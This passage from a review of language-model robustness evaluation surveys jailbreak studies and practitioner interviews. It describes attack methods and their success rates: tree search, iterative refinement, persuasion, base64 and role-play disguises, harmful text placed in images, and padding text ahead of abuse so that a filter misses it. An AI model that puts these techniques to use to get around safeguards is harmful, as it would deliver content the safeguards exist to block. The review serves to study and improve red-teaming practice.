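The review also mentions that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation didn't say. No test made of short sentences could find this fault, and HateCheck's items average 48 characters. Anyone could have hidden abuse from Perspective by putting a few harmless sentences before it, without running a search or altering a word. This is a reason for testers to examine the whole product as an attacker would, not only the model's grasp of language.

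### Attacks on recent chat models

The same questions about pooling and use arise with chat models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models through the ordinary customer interface. The test set had 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Another language model carried out the attacks, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the answer was harmful.

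Franco compared four kinds of attack. Tree search writes several versions of a request and develops the promising ones further. Iterative refinement is the PAIR attack described earlier. Persuasion reframes the request once and doesn't adjust it in response to the answer. Fixed disguises include codes and role-play. The table shows success rates in per cent, with a dash where Franco didn't run the attack.

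| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Iterative refinement (some categories incomplete or missing) | 7.66 | 4.70 | – |
| Persuasion | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17 | 0.04 | – |
| Tree search and persuasion together | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |

Tree search had the highest overall success rate against all three models, but a tester who used only that attack would miss a large difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1. The two are about equally robust to tree search, while persuasion worked more than twice as often on Fable 5.1 as on Opus 4.8. It also worked 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, the previous version. Persuasion needs no search, so it is the attack an ordinary user is most likely to try.

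Pooling all four kinds of attack on Opus 4.8 can hide even more. The combined success rate is 2.0% (1,315 of 66,954 attempts), but 70% of those attempts used fixed disguises, which almost never work. Adding more such attempts would lower the rate further without making the model any safer.

The strongest attack also depends on the subject of the request. Against Fable 5.1, persuasion had a higher success rate than tree search on requests about crime and economic offences (15.7% vs. 11.3%). Against Opus 4.8, iterative refinement did best on cybersecurity requests, at 18.5%, compared with 11.4% for tree search. Neither tree search nor persuasion exceeded 1.2% on cybersecurity requests against Fable 5.1. A company building a programming assistant would therefore have reason to prefer Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, although Fable 5.1 has the worse pooled rate.

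Some of the differences between the models may come from how they were tested. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, and a different model to guide the tree search. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 reverses if one or two judges are enough for a success. The judges saw only answers that an earlier automatic check had flagged, so they couldn't catch harmful answers it missed. Franco read a small sample of the confirmed successes and found most of them genuine, but nobody has checked them at scale.

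Fable 5 had low rates, but it also returned an empty reply to 44% of the attempts in the tree-search and persuasion tests, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7% and 10.1%. An empty reply protects against a harmful request, but the test set contained no harmless requests, so the study couldn't measure how often Fable 5 also turns away ordinary users. Perspective often made that error with people who objected to hate.

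Franco argues that at millions of interactions a day, even these low rates mean a steady stream of harmful answers. How large a stream depends on how people use the model:

expected harmful answers = number of requests × share that are attacks of this kind × success rate.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, and persuasion attacks succeed 7.63% of the time. If one request in 10,000 is such an attack, the service gives about 8 harmful answers a day. If one in 100 is, it gives 763. For the most dangerous subjects, even one harmful answer may be too many, and in that case whether the attack can succeed at all matters more than its success rate. For other subjects, the company needs to estimate what share of requests are attacks. It can do this from its own traffic, but outsiders can rarely check the estimate.

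## What practitioners say they need and do

Companies rarely publish how often people attack their systems or how they decide that a model is robust enough, so researchers have surveyed and interviewed practitioners. Some of these practitioners build products on another company's model, some try to break products before release, and others write the datasets of attacks that testers use.

### Early surveys found few tools and few attacks

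For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, mostly in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning models. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst called attacks on models "futuristic" and worried more about phishing emails and malware.

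Siva Kumar and colleagues asked each organisation which attack would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data, and only two chose adversarial examples. (The published counts add up to 29, although there were 28 organisations.) The researchers suspect that many chose poisoning because they remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse.

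One engineer, who did not expect any system to be immune to attack, wanted to know a system's expected performance and its failure modes. The engineer also asked, "If system is spoofed, what is the worst possible outcome?" An attack success rate would help estimate expected performance, but it would not identify the failure modes or the worst outcome. The study covered only failures caused by attackers, so it can't show whether its participants also worried about typos or dialects.

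Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Three of the five involved evasion, meaning inputs that fool a trained model. In one, job seekers gamed a recruitment system. The other two involved self-driving car errors that the respondents doubted anyone had caused deliberately. The remaining 19 replies described data breaches or ordinary security incidents, or were too vague to classify.

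Attacks may have been rare, or people may not have noticed them. Only 29% of respondents said they knew about attacks on machine learning. This sample was probably better informed than most, because the researchers recruited partly in online communities, including one for a robustness toolkit.

People who considered evasion irrelevant to their work mostly argued that no attacker could reach the model's inputs, that their application ruled evasion out, or that nobody had a motive. These are arguments about the threat model, and an attack success rate measured with full access to the model doesn't address them. But one respondent had seen users test different comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, and then share the results. A limit of three attempts per account would do little to stop users who share results.

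For a larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners how much access outsiders have to their models and data. All six of the most studied kinds of attack were possible against some systems, but research often assumed more access than attackers would have, including far more queries. Outsiders could usually either query a model and see its outputs or not reach it at all. These findings support the complaint that published attacks assume unrealistic conditions, but they don't show that the systems are safe, since some attacks need few queries. The survey left out people who worked only with ready-made chat models such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about products built on them.

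Some newer surveys are much smaller. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* and concluded that people educated in security worry more about attacks on models, while an education in machine learning makes no difference. The result for security education has a p-value of 0.017, but it was one of six such tests, and a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.008.

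### Deciding whether a jailbreak has succeeded

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before someone else does. For chat models, red teamers often use datasets of harmful requests. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who had created or reused such datasets. Twenty of them saw red teaming as a search through a huge space of possible prompts. They judged it by the attack success rate, the coverage of that space, and the variety of successful prompts. The other two treated it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or contradictions.

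The majority view is close to attack-centric evaluation, perhaps because 15 of the 22 participants were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The researchers had invited 16 people from industry and 60 others, and about a fifth of the industry group and a third of the others agreed to take part. Someone writing a paper has to show that a new method beats an old one. One participant had chosen a dataset because earlier papers used it, which made the comparison fair. A company testing its own product has less reason to make such comparisons. One of the participants did choose data based on the application, asking whether the model would work for an insurance company or as a customer service agent.

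Many participants found it hard to decide what counts as a success. A prompt might work on one model but not another, or work once and then fail. An answer might begin with a refusal and then give the harmful information anyway. One participant said that jailbreaks "aren't always as harmful as they seem". For example, a model asked how to build a bomb may give instructions that are wrong or fictional. The tester then has to decide whether to count any attempt to answer, or only instructions that work. Counting any attempt suits a developer who wants the model to refuse such requests, but someone estimating the danger to the public would count only instructions that work.

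Participants were also unsure whether reproducing an Ed Sheeran lyric breaks copyright, and whether a question about smoking cannabis is harmful when laws differ between countries. One participant removed 100 copyright requests from HarmBench because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them. Even if he was right to remove them, a success rate on the remaining requests is not comparable with one on the full set.

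Participants used automated judges mainly because there was too much to read. One had run a competition that produced over two million chats, which would take a full-time reader about 17 years at a minute per chat. People willing to judge harmful answers were also hard to recruit.

Participants used these judges but did not fully trust them. One complained that a judge could give the same prompt different scores, which matches the experiments on repeated judging described earlier. Another warned that researchers adopt judges without first testing them on the task. Good judges are also expensive to run. OpenAI cut off one laboratory's access because its harmful test requests broke the company's terms of use.

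Eight participants had people check at least some of the results, but most had no set criteria for choosing the checkers. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, though one pointed out that only a professional could tell whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate. Without such experts, testers can't reliably tell whether an answer that looks dangerous really is.

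### Red teaming inside companies

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations by October 2024. The team starts from the harm a failure could cause and works backwards to the ways someone could bring it about. For each case it identifies the system, the person using it, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The person may be an ordinary user with no bad intentions. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when such a user gets it by accident than when an attacker has worked to obtain it.

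A model's abilities also determine which tests are worth running. Larger models can often decode requests written in base64, a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. An attack in base64 may therefore work on a large model, but testers would waste their time trying it on a small one that can't decode the request.

In one operation, a model that accepts both text and images usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the same kind of request was written on an image. In another, the team found an outdated video-processing component that could give an attacker access to internal resources, a fault that testing the language model alone would not have revealed. The product's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

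Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple techniques often work as well as gradient-based attacks, which take a lot of computation and need model access that most commercial products don't provide. They recommend trying simple techniques first because real attackers are more likely to use them. But they publish no success rates to support the comparison, and simple attacks can miss important changes in robustness. In the experiments on computation described earlier, safety training made Qwen3 more resistant to rewritten requests but more vulnerable to GCG, a gradient-based attack.

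Microsoft's team also uses automated attacks, including PAIR, through its own toolkit, PyRIT. Finding one harmful answer doesn't show how often the prompt produces such answers or which similar prompts would work. Running many attempts automatically helps the team estimate how likely the failure is, so a rate is useful to the team once they have identified a specific failure. To look for gender bias in an image generator, for example, the team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the images by hand. Fifty images are enough to reveal a common pattern, but about 60% of such tests would miss a failure that occurs 1% of the time.

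The account is a company's description of its own work. It omits how many failures the team found, what share of them developers fixed, and how many problems customers later encountered.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Five were university researchers, and more than half of the 17 had less than a year of experience. Testing usually began after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release, when a serious problem would be expensive to fix. One participant's boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win. Another team was told to stop after it paused a weather-forecasting system's sensors.

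Some participants tested only whether a model would produce words from a list of banned terms, which in one case had four to five thousand entries. Passing such a test may satisfy a regulator, but a model can give harmful advice without using any of the words. The participant who worked from that list recalled a manager telling testers to avoid attacks already documented online, assuming engineers would have fixed those weaknesses. This instruction rewards novelty, as attack papers do, and risks leaving old weaknesses untested.

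Eleven of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their work. Nobody compared the tools with manual testing, so this doesn't show that people would have found more failures by hand.

*PersonaTeaming* (2026) adds that red teaming in industry competes for time with other release work and increasingly involves product managers and policy analysts who may not know the technical terms. The field also lacks an agreed procedure. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed recent cases and warned that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater", a description that would also fit a test the defenders are supposed to win.

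### Scores that don't tell a team what to change

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who work on products built with language models, including tools for medical notes and legal research. The interviews took place between February and May 2025 and covered evaluation in general, of which robustness is only a part. Seventeen participants collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts in the product's field, and 13 used automated tests. Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying the system informally to see whether its answers seemed right. None ran a full set of benchmarks such as MMLU on their product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for this purpose.

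Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble turning results into improvements. One team measured groundedness, or whether the customer's documents supported the answers. One member asked, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" The engineers planned only to watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. The team had chosen this measure partly because product managers could understand it. Another participant reported a single F1 score for the same reason, although precision and recall would have shown which kind of error was more common.

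Participants found specific failures more useful. One wanted to know which part of a user's experience was poor and why. Another listed the things that must not happen, turned them into requirements, and wrote tests for each. When a test fails, the team knows which requirement the product has broken.

Even a specific complaint may not be enough for developers to know what to fix. A young Black woman who tried one team's chatbot found it patronising, which the developers had not noticed. They accepted the criticism but did not know whether to change the chatbot's instructions, its persona or the length of its answers. In products that also search documents, the fault may be in the search rather than the language model.

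These interviews partly support the claim by Chen and colleagues that practitioners learn little from a success rate. But a robustness profile could also leave a team unsure how to fix a problem. The team can learn from a low score for typos that the model handles them badly, but not whether to retrain the model, correct the spelling first or change the prompt. It would need to test those repairs separately.

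Van der Maden and colleagues argue that researchers should help teams make informal checks more systematic instead of trying to replace them. Their participants considered such checks indispensable, but the interviews can't show whether teams that rely on them release better products. Zhou and colleagues found a similar preference in an older survey of people who evaluate text generation, 71% of whom trusted manual inspection more than automated measures. Yet 77% carried out evaluations mainly to report results in academic papers, where a familiar score makes comparison easier.

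### Which decisions use rates and which use failures

None of these studies directly asked people which decisions they base on an attack success rate. The table therefore uses examples from the interviews and Microsoft's account, and also includes other scores.

| Decision | How people use rates and scores | How people use specific failures |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | To shorten the list of candidates, using public leaderboards | To compare answers to the product's own prompts |
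| Releasing a product | To check it against a required standard | To argue for a delay or a redesign |
| Repairing a product | To estimate how often a known failure occurs | To find the cause and test whether a repair worked |
| Monitoring a product | To watch for changes in a score or in user ratings | To investigate complaints and screenshots from users |

No example clearly shows a company releasing or holding back a product because of its attack success rate. Deadlines and managers often mattered more than either kind of evidence. One participant in the study by van der Maden and colleagues described teams that heard about a problem late in development, released the product anyway and never fixed it, a decision that a more accurate test would not have changed.

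A company needs to know what attack success rate it would accept before it can use that rate to guide a release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes lowering attack success rates as the main challenge in improving robustness, but also calls for clearer guidance on how such evidence should inform the decision to accept a risk. An acceptable rate depends on how many attacks the company expects and how many harmful answers it would tolerate, as in the calculation at the end of the last section.

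Success rates are more clearly useful to the dataset creators whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, because they need to decide which attack method works better. Microsoft's team uses repeated rounds of attack and repair, and could measure progress by comparing success rates on the same test before and after each repair. The team would still need new attacks to check that the repair hadn't made the model resistant only to the old ones.

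### An audit guide based on attacks

*AdversNLP*, a framework from a 2023 workshop on adversarial machine learning, is meant to make attack tools useful to companies. It extends the TextAttack toolkit and adds a guide for auditing NLP applications. Auditors run attacks adapted to the application and report the results as key performance indicators. This meets a need that organisations expressed in the 2020 interviews, when most of them lacked tools and were looking for guidance.

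A performance indicator can also hide problems with the score it is based on. If an auditor tightened an attack's filters, the attack's success rate would fall, as TextFooler's did, and a manager who saw only the indicator might think the model had improved. Auditors would have to keep the attack, its filters and its budget fixed, and have people check a sample of the successful attacks.

The abstract of *AdversNLP* reports that attacks pose a severe threat, but it mentions no trial with auditors or developers and no application that became more robust after an audit, so there is little evidence that the guide helped anyone. The same is true of the advice to developers that Chen and colleagues drew from their robustness reports.

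The CheckList user study came closer to measuring a benefit because it counted the faults people found, but it did not track whether those faults were fixed. A fuller trial could give some teams attack success rates and others robustness profiles or lists of specific failures, and allow every team the same time for repairs. Researchers could then test the repaired products on new inputs from real users and on attacks no team had seen.
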